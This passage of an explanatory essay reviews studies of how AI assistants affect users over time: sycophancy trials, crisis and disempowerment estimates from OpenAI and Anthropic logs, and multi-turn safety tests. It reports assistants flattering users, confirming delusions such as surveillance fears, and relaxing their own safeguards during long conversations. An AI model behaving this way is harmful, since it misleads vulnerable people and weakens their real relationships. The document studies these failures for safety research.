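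The states' allegations remain unproven. When Mondaq's survey appeared, the court in the Raine case had not decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death. Unlike the coroner in Molly Russell's case, the families have chat logs, which can preserve both sides of a conversation in order and let a court follow how the answers changed over weeks. The logs cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot, and plaintiffs naturally quote the worst passages. If the cases reach trial, OpenAI may have to produce the full logs and the A/B results for GPT-4o, including the return rates that it left out of its own accounts.

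## Long-term and population studies of AI assistants

The chat logs in the lawsuits mostly come from people who died. To learn how assistants affect other users, researchers have given volunteers a chatbot for days or weeks, and companies have searched stored user conversations for signs of trouble. The trials come closest to testing how a sympathetic answer every evening affects a lonely user, but the longest lasted four weeks.

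### Four weeks of daily use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest trial, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages, or about eleven per person per day. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned people to type to the chatbot, speak to one with a neutral voice or speak to one with a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. The outcomes included loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

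In the updated report, the assigned conditions had no significant effect. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot but not the amount of use, so the second result is only an association. Lonelier people may have turned to the chatbot more, much as teenagers who already felt bad may have sought out troubling posts on Instagram. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but it can't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that makes someone both feel worse and write more. A trial that randomly asked some people to use the chatbot less could show whether heavier use makes people feel worse. Everyone in this trial had a chatbot, so the lack of an effect means that the kinds of use did not detectably differ. The trial did not test whether having a chatbot is better than having none.

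### Evidence that companions reduce loneliness

Some experiments have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier paper led by De Freitas, people talked to a companion chatbot over seven days and became less lonely. Before that, most evidence came from interviews with current users of such apps, and people the apps hadn't helped would probably have stopped using them.

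A companion's effect also depends on what it replaces. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study it describes, texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a companion. But the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. A companion may well be an improvement for a user who would otherwise spend the evening watching videos, but perhaps not for one who would otherwise have called a friend.

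### One conversation with a sycophantic assistant

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how an AI's agreement affects people in a quarrel. In the first experiment, 804 people read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either took the narrator's side or agreed with Reddit, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. People who got the sycophantic version were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. They were also more convinced that they had been right.

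Although the sycophantic answers made people less willing to reconcile, participants rated them about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who scored answers by user ratings would therefore have preferred the sycophantic version.

Some single-response scores can detect the problem. Cheng and colleagues also gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts in which Reddit users had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and in 51% of cases the models told the poster that he or she was not at fault. This per-response evaluation found the sycophancy because it compared each answer with an outside verdict instead of asking the user.

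The experiments measured people's intentions and did not track whether they actually apologized. In the first experiment, the comparison answer told people they were wrong, so part of the 28% difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize rather than agreement making them less willing. A later experiment with 1,099 people compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologize, so both results can be right.

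### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

That later experiment is one of several that Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their main trial, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no assistant, and followed them for three weeks. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's sycophantic update. People with an assistant had twelve conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the user might be doing something unwise, so that uncritical support could do harm.

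The table compares the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the assistant for advice, relative to friends and family | +0.19* |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20* |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 |
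| Intellectual humility | +0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 |

On the seven-point scale, average satisfaction was 5.51 among people who used the sycophantic assistant and 5.70 among those who used the neutral one. A difference of 0.20 standard deviations would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People who used the neutral assistant felt more understood by humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points among those who used the sycophantic one.

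The evidence is suggestive but limited. Of the trial's four primary outcomes, only the inclination to ask the assistant for advice changed. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, though it was preregistered. The difference in satisfaction is also relative to the neutral assistant, so it doesn't show that the sycophantic one left people less satisfied than no assistant would have.

The three-week trial showed little sign of harm building up with repetition. The shift toward asking the assistant for advice appeared early and persisted. Only the feeling of being understood grew from session to session, even though the assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects would grow or level off over months.

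The effects were also not concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI. In Williams and colleagues' training experiment with simulated users, by contrast, the model learned to harm a susceptible 2%. But at that rate, a trial with about 340 people in each group would have only about seven susceptible people in each, far too few to detect an effect on them.

A grader checking individual answers for flattery could have told the two assistants apart, and the researchers used a language model to do this on a sample of conversations. But the grader couldn't have known that flattery would change how people felt about their friends. The clearest contribution of a trial lasting weeks is that it can show when a property of single answers causes harm outside the conversation, and so how much weight a developer should give that property.

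Leaving the choice to users would probably not fix the problem. In another of the experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with about a third if style had made no difference. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

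An assistant's advice affects people only if they follow it, and they seem willing to follow some of it but not all. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalized models, cites a study in which people reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. It also cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified.

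### From a rate to a headcount

Trials of a thousand people are too small to measure rare crises well, so companies have to study those in their own logs. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of weekly users who showed possible signs of a crisis or of unhealthy attachment. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied those shares by ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users.

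| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

(The message figure for suicide also counts less explicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together.)

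When an assistant has many users, a test can miss a problem that affects many people because it appears in only a tiny share of messages. A random sample of 2,000 messages would be expected to contain 0.2 with signs of psychosis or mania, and about four in five of these samples would contain none. The assistant could answer all such messages badly and still pass. OpenAI says that, for this reason, it doesn't rely only on measurements of real use and also tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations.

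The same rarity makes the headcount unreliable. Suppose 0.05% of 800 million users, or 400,000 people, are in a given kind of crisis. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 320,000 people correctly and about 800,000 wrongly, for a reported rate of 0.14%. Nearly three-quarters of the headcount would be false alarms, even though the detector is right about 99.9% of people not in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases. The count also misses people in crisis who never mention it to a chatbot.

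Even a perfect count of users in distress would not show how many ChatGPT had harmed. As OpenAI points out, mental distress exists in every society, and a service with 800 million users will have many users who experience it. The estimates have no comparison group, so they can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. They do show how many people are affected by the quality of its answers when they are in distress. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced answers that fell short of its own standards in these conversations by 65% to 80%, but it did not say how common such answers had been in real use. Its outside clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

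### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at what the assistant did as well as at the state of the user. The researchers, from Anthropic and two other institutions, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could lead someone astray:

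- reality distortion, where the user may come away with false beliefs
- value judgment distortion, where the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong
- action distortion, where the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a breakup message the assistant wrote

This disempowerment is called "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to do. In severe cases of reality distortion, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED".

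Severe reality distortion potential occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). Software accounted for roughly 40% of use, so an average over all conversations understates the risk for someone asking about their marriage.

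These figures count conversations, and the number of people affected depends on how the severe cases are distributed among users. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had five a week would have an 18% chance of at least one severe case in a year. If a small group of users accounted for nearly all the cases, most people would never have one and a few would have many. The study looked at conversations rather than single responses, but it did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so it can't distinguish these possibilities or measure cumulative exposure.

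The study found that in most groups of conversations with reality distortion potential, the problem escalated within the conversation. The user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built a larger theory on it. Claude usually contributed by agreeing with the user and rarely made things up outright. A grader who saw only the first mild agreement might have let it pass.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was still above average when the transcript suggested that the user had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's judgment in ways that did not fit their own values, probably because they often said they regretted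 it. User ratings can therefore help identify harm that users notice, but users tend to rate conversations favorably when they don't notice the harm.

The ratings show only an association. People who enjoy being agreed with may rate everything more generously, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer. Disempowerment potential also rose in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people giving ratings may have changed, and the researchers could not identify a cause.

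They then tested whether a reward model would have the same bias. They wrote 360 prompts that invited bad answers, had Claude generate 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers. The reward model did not strongly prefer such answers, which is better than the thumbs data would suggest. But it did not reliably reject them either, even though avoiding them would seem to be part of being honest and harmless.

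### Better stories, less variety

Some effects don't show up even in a complete record of one person's conversations. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories and let some of them, chosen at random, get ideas from a language model. Other people rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained the most. But these stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote unaided did.

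Suppose ten stories written without AI score 6 out of 10 and have ten different plots, while ten written with its help score 8 but share three plots. Someone reading a single story is better off with an assisted one, but an editor who needs ten different stories for an anthology is worse off, and scoring each story separately would not reveal the problem. Because Doshi and Hauser assigned the ideas at random, the loss of variety they found was caused by the AI's help. Whether that loss is harmful is less clear, because people outside an experiment give a chatbot more varied requests, and a developer could make the suggestions more varied too.

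Switching to another company's model may not restore much variety. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that language models give repetitive answers to open-ended requests, and that different models' answers are similar. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

Models' mistakes also overlap, and shared errors like these make averaging over many people fail. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, random errors would match about 33% of the time. If employers use such models to screen applications, a candidate whom one model wrongly rejects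 is more likely to be rejected by the next employer's model too. Each model's accuracy score would be the same whether or not the models made mistakes about the same people.

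## Requested answers and recommended posts: limits of the comparison

Feeds such as Instagram work mainly by push, choosing what to show users without a request, while assistants such as ChatGPT work mainly by pull, responding to what users ask for. Nearly all the evidence about ranking comes from push systems, so its relevance to assistants depends partly on how much a request protects the person who makes it.

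Having to ask for each answer does protect people to some extent. The fifteen-year-old lingered on one post and got a hundred more like it. If she had asked an assistant one question about skipping lunch, she would have got one answer, and another only if she asked again. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, notes that assistants usually give a single output and then stop, whereas feeds often scroll without end.

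A request usually sets little more than the topic of the answer. Suppose a man asks whether his friend was wrong to cancel dinner twice. The assistant can treat this as a question about rudeness or about what may be going on in the friend's life, and it can leave out the obvious suggestion of asking her. It may also end by offering to draft a message breaking off the friendship. If he types "yes", the draft counts as something he requested. If he asks one question and then accepts nine such offers, the assistant has proposed the subject of nine of the ten answers he gets.

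### Seven differences

| Feature | Feed | Assistant | Effect on aggregate harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | The system | The user | Less likely |
| Who wrote the content | Many people | One model | More likely if the model has a slant |
| Competition for a slot | A thousand or more posts compete | The user gets one answer | Less likely, but omissions are harder to see |
| Authors adapting to the algorithm | Common | Mostly absent | Less likely |
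| Who else can see it | Often many people | Usually only the company | Harder to see |
| What the system learns | Mostly inferences from behavior | Also what the user tells it | Could go either way |
| Who is legally the speaker | The person who posted | Unsettled | Less likely if companies are liable |

Having to ask an assistant for an answer protects people least when they keep returning to the same worry. They choose the topic themselves, so having to ask does not reduce their exposure to it, and an earlier answer may have prompted the new question.

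Authorship matters because a feed can only choose among existing posts, while an assistant can write whatever fits the conversation. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, explains that social platforms moderate in layers, applying stricter standards to what they recommend than to what they host. In an assistant, one model produces the content, ranks it and suggests what to do next, so a developer cannot host a doubtful answer without recommending it.

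One model also answers millions of people. If a million users ask about a persistent cough and one answer in five omits the same warning sign, 200,000 people are not told about it, even if every answer reads well. A feed would show them posts by many authors, who would probably leave out different things. The correlation problem from the theory of feeds is therefore worse for assistants, but it is easier to fix, because a developer who notices the omission can correct it for everybody in one update.

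Unlike a recommended post, an assistant's answer doesn't compete with many others for a place in a feed, although developers do select for pleasing answers during training. But the user also has nothing to compare the answer with. Somebody scrolling a feed may reach a post that contradicts the last one, and researchers studying Twitter could compare the ranked posts with the chronological ones. To measure what an assistant leaves out, a researcher has to construct a baseline, for example by putting the same question to several models. Appel adds that developers train models to avoid some material before users see anything, so users may not realize that moderation has taken place.

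Feeds and assistants differ most in who writes the content. Nobody writes ChatGPT's answers in the hope of a larger audience, so ChatGPT has no equivalent of the Polish party that told Facebook it had shifted to negative messaging to suit the algorithm. The main exception is web search, where ChatGPT selects sources and so gives website owners a reason to write for it.

Private conversations are much harder to study than feeds. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, writes that outsiders can study a feed by recording what it shows, at least for public profiles, as researchers did with bots on YouTube. Only the user and the company can see a chat, so an auditor may have to ask people to donate their conversations. Forum AI notes that platforms often caught misinformation by the speed and pattern of resharing,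 a signal moderators don't have in one-to-one chats.

Because the exchange is also private, nobody else can reply that the advice is terrible, which makes a bad run of answers more likely to continue. But privacy removes a social reward for outrage too. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a study in which people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage online were more likely to express it again. A user who rages at a chatbot gets no likes from friends, though the chatbot may agree with him.

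The company, by contrast, can see more than a platform could. Belli points out that social media companies infer preferences from behavior, whereas chatbot users state theirs directly, sometimes along with secrets and medical details. An assistant can also ask users for information. In October 2026 OpenAI began letting free users in the United States connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT, according to its *Napomene o izdanju* (2026), a Croatian page of its release notes. The same month it introduced locked chats, which are hidden from the user's regular history. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* (2026) states that retention and model-improvement settings stay the same, so locking a chat hides it from somebody who borrows the phone but not from OpenAI.

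What an assistant learns about a user could make harm more or less likely. A girl who tells an assistant that she is recovering from an eating disorder gives it a reason to answer carefully, whereas her social media feed could detect only that she lingered on a post. But a manipulative system could use the same disclosure to identify how she is vulnerable.

The law is least settled on who is speaking. Section 230 covers what a platform's users post, and an assistant's answer isn't another user's post, so its developer probably has a weaker claim to that protection. Forum AI reports that Air Canada lost a case before a civil tribunal after arguing that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity". In *Garcia*, the judge did not accept Character Technologies' argument that the First Amendment shielded its chatbot's responses. According to Forum AI, the judge also ruled that the output was a product,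 but according to a survey of the case law in Mondaq, the court left that question open. Liability would give developers a strong reason to prevent harm, but it would probably work better against a single terrible answer that a lawyer can quote than against a year of answers that were each slightly too agreeable.

### Assistants that start the exchange

Several companies have tried to make assistants more like feeds. In September 2025 OpenAI released Pulse, which researched topics overnight and gave paying subscribers five to ten cards each morning (Bloomberg, *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing*, 2025). OpenAI argued in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* that asking is "limited by what you know to ask for". This is fair, since a person with a treatable illness may not know what to ask to discover it.

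Pulse chose its topics from users' past chats, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, any apps they had connected, and news and trends. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* says every topic went through safety checks against the company's policies. Such checks are item-level moderation, and they would pass a card about loneliness every morning for a month. But Pulse showed far fewer items than a social media feed. *ChatGPT Pulse Delivers Curated News and Insights* (Urdiales Antelo, 2025) reports that it stopped after a handful of updates with the message "That's all for today."

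OpenAI retired Pulse in June 2026 and moved proactive updates into scheduled tasks, which users set up themselves, saying it had learned that such features work best when users can steer them. *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub* (Tarre, 2026) describes tasks that notify people by phone or email, or that check for changes and send a message only when there is something to report. The tasks could run at most once an hour and might pause if the user stopped paying attention to them, whereas few feeds stop when a user loses interest. In August OpenAI gave free users up to three active tasks and let Plus and Pro subscribers create tasks that respond to a new email or Slack message, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

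A scheduled task is a standing request, so it falls between a requested answer and a recommended post. A user who asks for a reminder to water the plants has chosen everything that matters. OpenAI also suggests asking for "daily suggestions based on my past chats and emails". That one request may produce 365 briefings a year, with ChatGPT choosing the subjects.

In June 2026 some users of the Meta AI app found a "For You" section of articles written by a model, with clickbait headlines and no sources. Infobae's *Meta prueba un 'feed' de artículos 'clickbait' generados por IA* (2026), relaying a report in The Verge, gives the example of an article about a royal butler who had finally settled whether to pour the milk first. The Verge's journalist traced the story to a 2018 BBC comedy. Meta said the feed was a limited test that it would remove. While the feed ran, one company's software both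 wrote the articles and recommended them, so users had neither the protection of choosing what to ask for nor the variety that comes from many authors.

Feeds of AI-made video share more features with social media than AI assistants do. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes OpenAI's Sora as a social media app for sharing short AI-generated videos. The app went viral in the fall of 2025. It closed on April 26, 2026, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to close it to OpenAI's wish to narrow its focus and to the computing power Sora used.

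Meta launched Vibes, a feed made up entirely of AI-generated clips, inside the Meta AI app in September 2025 and later tested a separate app in Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today's *Meta's Testing a Standalone AI Video App*. Creative Bloq's *Forget Instagram, Meta's new social media app swaps photos and reels* still listed Vibes among Meta's experiments in August 2026. That month, Meta also released Pocket, a scrollable feed of AI-made minigames that people can repost and remix, in the United States (Engadget's *Meta's app for creating generative AI minigames is now available*).

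People can now also get AI-made video without choosing a special app. In *Facebook AI Slop Has Grown So Dark*, Tangermann quotes Jagjit Chawla, Facebook's vice president of product, as saying that the recommendation algorithm shows more AI-generated content to people who seem interested in it and less to people who signal that they aren't. In these feeds, posts still compete, authors want attention and the system learns from viewing, so the evidence about ranking applies almost directly. It applies much less directly to a chatbot that answers questions.

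### Two positions on what carries over

Li, Jiang and Liu think the mechanisms found in feeds are worth looking for in chatbots. They propose the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. A trajectory is the history of someone's use of an AI system, including how the user changes, and trajectory neglect is the "underestimation of harms that depend on histories of AI use or deployment". They argue that it happens when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. One symptom is concluding that a system is safe for long-term use because no sampled answer was unacceptable.

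One example is a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. In each answer, the assistant acknowledges his distress and offers a plausible interpretation. Over many sessions, it may learn which explanations he accepts and offer more of them, making alternatives harder for him to consider.

The feedback loop may also be tighter with a chatbot than in a feed, for four reasons. A chatbot can write a new justification in response to a particular objection, whereas a feed has to find an existing one. Users explain why they disliked a suggestion, which gives the system more information than a swipe. Memory, where it is switched on, carries both useful facts and mistaken assumptions into later conversations. And the same assistant may help with work, relationships and shopping, so what it infers in one area can affect its advice in another.

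Li and colleagues call this a hypothesis about design and do not claim to have compared the size of the effects. They also distinguish between adapting within a conversation, retrieving stored information and changing the model itself, because an assistant can do one without the others. They rightly note that harms may be less visible without being less significant, but low visibility is not evidence that a harm is large. They partly address this by asking researchers to specify the adverse outcome they are looking for.

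The case against the comparison is that most of the damaging mechanisms in feeds depend on other people. The highlights in the model by Germano and colleagues and Facebook's downstream prediction both work by reaching other readers. Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, a 2024 essay that mostly stresses the similarities between social media and AI, describes virality as the chance for any user to reach a global audience within minutes. An assistant's answer has no such audience unless someone copies it elsewhere. If these mechanisms caused most of the harm, the best evidence against ranking mostly doesn't apply to assistants.

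Users also have more control over an assistant than over a feed, because they can tell it to argue the other side. Many pay for it, and subscription revenue doesn't grow with longer conversations as advertising revenue does. Both points have weakened since Appel described leading AI companies as leaning toward subscriptions. Belli notes that OpenAI now shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users, and in the three-week trial's companion experiment, people given a choice most often wanted the sycophantic assistant.

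Applying lessons from social media feeds to assistants could also lead to bad fixes. If a feed shows someone a hundred dieting posts, mixing in other topics is a sensible remedy, but a man who asks an assistant about his insulin every day needs consistent answers. Li and colleagues themselves warn against assistants that become confrontational when a conversation becomes repetitive, and cite research in which seeing opposing views on social media increased polarization.

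Neither side claims that chatbots harm people in the same way feeds do. They disagree about whether a feedback loop between one person and one system can do serious damage without other users involved.

### An observation that would decide it

Researchers could answer this with a long trial that randomly varies whether the assistant remembers past conversations and whether it tends to agree. They would count how often each person's messages seek confirmation of a grievance, and measure something outside the chat, such as time spent with friends.

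Suppose such messages start at 10% of the total in every group. In the group whose assistant is agreeable and has memory, the share grows by a tenth each week, while in the other groups it shrinks by a twentieth. After three weeks the shares are 13% and 9%, a gap that a small trial could easily miss. After twenty weeks they are 67% and 4%. A widening gap, along with worse outcomes outside the chat, would support Li and colleagues. If the gap stayed small for six months, the lesson about feedback from social media feeds would be a poor guide to assistants, although a fixed harm from each flattering answer could still add up.

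Researchers could then give everyone the same neutral assistant and check whether the groups still asked different questions. People might keep their new habits of asking, just as X users kept following accounts they had started following under the ranked feed.

To show that the loop is tighter than in a feed, researchers would also need a comparable measurement from a feed, such as how much one week's posts change what the same person lingers on the next week. They would probably need a platform's help to get that measurement. They could run the memory comparison without such help, because outsiders can build a chatbot on a commercial model, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, and decide what it remembers.

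## Tests of AI assistants beyond the single response

A developer deciding next week whether to release a new model can't wait six months for a trial, but it can test single answers in the meantime. Such tests are the right ones for some failures. If an assistant gives someone a calorie target below the safe minimum, the answer is bad regardless of what came earlier in the conversation.

The developer can also put the same prompts to every new version, which can locate a problem faster than a long study. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports such a test, with prompts in seven languages on 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt, the model avoided helping with harmful requests 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic traced most of the drop to questions about illegal drugs.

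Such tests become less informative as scores approach 100%. Anthropic reported that three Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately to clearly risky prompts about self-harm between 98.6% and 99.3% of the time. OpenAI built a harder test set around cases its existing models handled badly because its standard tests had become "relatively saturated", according to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). OpenAI reported that GPT-5's mental-health score on the harder set rose from 27% to 93% after an update in October 2025. Much of that gain is probably real, but the starting score was low partly because the set was built from existing models' failures.

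### Simulated users

To test whole conversations, Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user, including the user's aims and tactics. Another Claude model plays the user and writes each message in response to the tested model's last answer. The conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic has tested Fable 5.1 this way.

| Topic | Single answers, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations on claude.ai |
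|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

The extra chances to fail in a longer conversation can't explain the whole gap. If each answer had an independent 0.7% chance of failing, about 7% of ten-answer conversations would fail, but 40% did in the self-harm test. The simulated users also push harder than a single prompt does, and the grading differs, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of length alone. Still, Anthropic's reviewers saw the model relax limits it had set earlier in a conversation, which a test of single answers cannot detect.

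OpenAI introduced similar tests before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant, but the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the share of messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, not the share of conversations. For self-harm, 91.1% of messages complied. The share of ten-answer conversations with no failures would be 39% if the failures were spread evenly, but could be about 91% if they were concentrated in a few conversations. Readers therefore can't compare OpenAI's score with Anthropic's 60%.

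A simulated user can't become lonelier or stop calling friends, so these tests measure the assistant's behavior but not its effects on people. Anthropic faced this limit when it tested how well a version of the model without safeguards could run influence campaigns. The score fell within the range for the company's harmful manipulation threshold, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

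The tests in these cards mostly score one conversation at a time. To test how an assistant treats a lonely user who returns every evening, a developer could run sixty sessions with the same simulated user and the assistant's memory switched on. Graders would check whether the assistant still suggests calling a friend as often in session 60 as in session 1. Repeating the test with memory switched off would show how much memory contributes to any change. The sessions might take only an afternoon to run, but without data from real users, the developer would have to guess how the assistant's answers change the user over time.

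### The smallest useful holdout

A company can collect that data from real users by keeping a random group of them, called a holdout, on an older version for months. OpenAI used A/B tests, a shorter form of this, to estimate how often GPT-5.1 gave undesirable answers in sensitive situations. It warned that the estimates had wide error bars because such answers are rare and the tests are fairly small. The tests also counted bad answers, whereas a holdout could measure how users are doing.

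Suppose two versions of an assistant each score 99.9% on single answers, so graders reject two in 2,000. The new version takes the user's side slightly more often, always in answers that pass. After three months, 20% of people on the old version say they often feel lonely, compared with 21% on the new one. Detecting that difference requires, in each group,

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

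people, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. Here n is about 25,600.

The holdout can be smaller because everyone else is already on the new version. If the company surveys a very large number of them, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the holdout, which then needs at least about 12,600 respondents. If only one person in five answers, the company has to hold back 63,000 people, which is still fewer than one in 10,000 of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025. One percentage point of those users is eight million people. The three-week trial of a sycophantic assistant had about 340 people in each group, so it could reliably have detected only a change of about nine points or more in an outcome like this.

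Tests for changes in rare outcomes require far more people. To detect a rise from 0.15% to 0.165% in the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning, a company would need about 1.1 million people in each group.

Holdouts are also slow. OpenAI published its account of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and had shipped GPT-5.3 Instant by the end of February, so a six-month holdout would have produced results for a model that OpenAI had already replaced twice. A permanent holdout would cover several updates, but people kept on an old model might leave for a competitor. The company would also have to give the holdout group any urgent safety fix, which would make the two groups more alike.

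### Results for vulnerable groups

The one-point rise might come entirely from the 5% of users who have nobody to talk to. If loneliness in that group rose from 50% to 70%, a test could detect it with about 90 of them on each version. A random sample would need 1,800 people per version to include that many, so a developer should ask about social ties at the start. It should also decide in advance which groups to compare, because checking twenty groups will produce one false positive on average.

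OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives separate results for users under 18 in six categories, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. Astra did better than its predecessor in all six. The scores are again for individual answers to deliberately difficult cases, so they don't measure how often teenagers get bad answers.

For disordered eating, Anthropic publishes scores for single answers, but its experts review longer conversations without scoring them. They found that when a user described restricting food, Fable 5.1 still tended to calculate calorie figures, mostly to persuade the user to eat more. A grader could defend each answer, but someone with an eating disorder might use the figures as targets.

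Some groups of users, such as people with delusions, are too small for a general test to include. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Dupré (2026) reports that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs, some of them dangerous. These chats were chosen because the user was delusional, so they can't show how common the problem is, but developers can use them to make simulated users more realistic.

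### Measures over many answers

Some faults appear only when a tester compares answers. A thin answer to one side of a political dispute, for example, might look fine on its own. Anthropic's political test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing sides, and a grader checks whether the model treats both sides with similar depth and quality. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did so in 98.3% of pairs, up from 94.9% for its predecessor.

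The direction of errors matters too. In one question from a standard benchmark on social bias, a model must say which of two book-club organizers was forgetful, the 78-year-old or the 22-year-old. Two models could each get 90% of such questions right, one with its errors split evenly and the other with every error blaming the older person. Across a million users, only the second would consistently push judgments against older people. On benchmark questions where the text supplied the answer, Fable 5.1 was right 89.9% of the time, and its errors leaned slightly away from stereotypes.

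To measure variety, a tester can put one request to the assistant many times, group similar answers and calculate

effective number of answers = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

If 70% of the suggested business ideas are food trucks and three other ideas get 10% each, the result is 1.9. Ten equally common ideas would give 10. The result should be compared with a baseline, such as the variety in people's own ideas. For a question with one correct answer, such as the boiling point of water, it should be 1.

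### Usage logs

Evaluators can use conversation logs to choose which topics to test. In one privacy-preserving design, a language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size.

Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT* cites a *New York Times* investigation that found an internal OpenAI document estimating that about 15% of conversations were requests for life advice. OpenAI said it had worked with mental-health experts on a test of how new versions answer hard questions about relationships. Anthropic began a similar study with a million conversations. It found that Claude sometimes interpreted a friendly exchange as romantic interest, or blamed a partner based on one side of the story, and changed the model's training in response.

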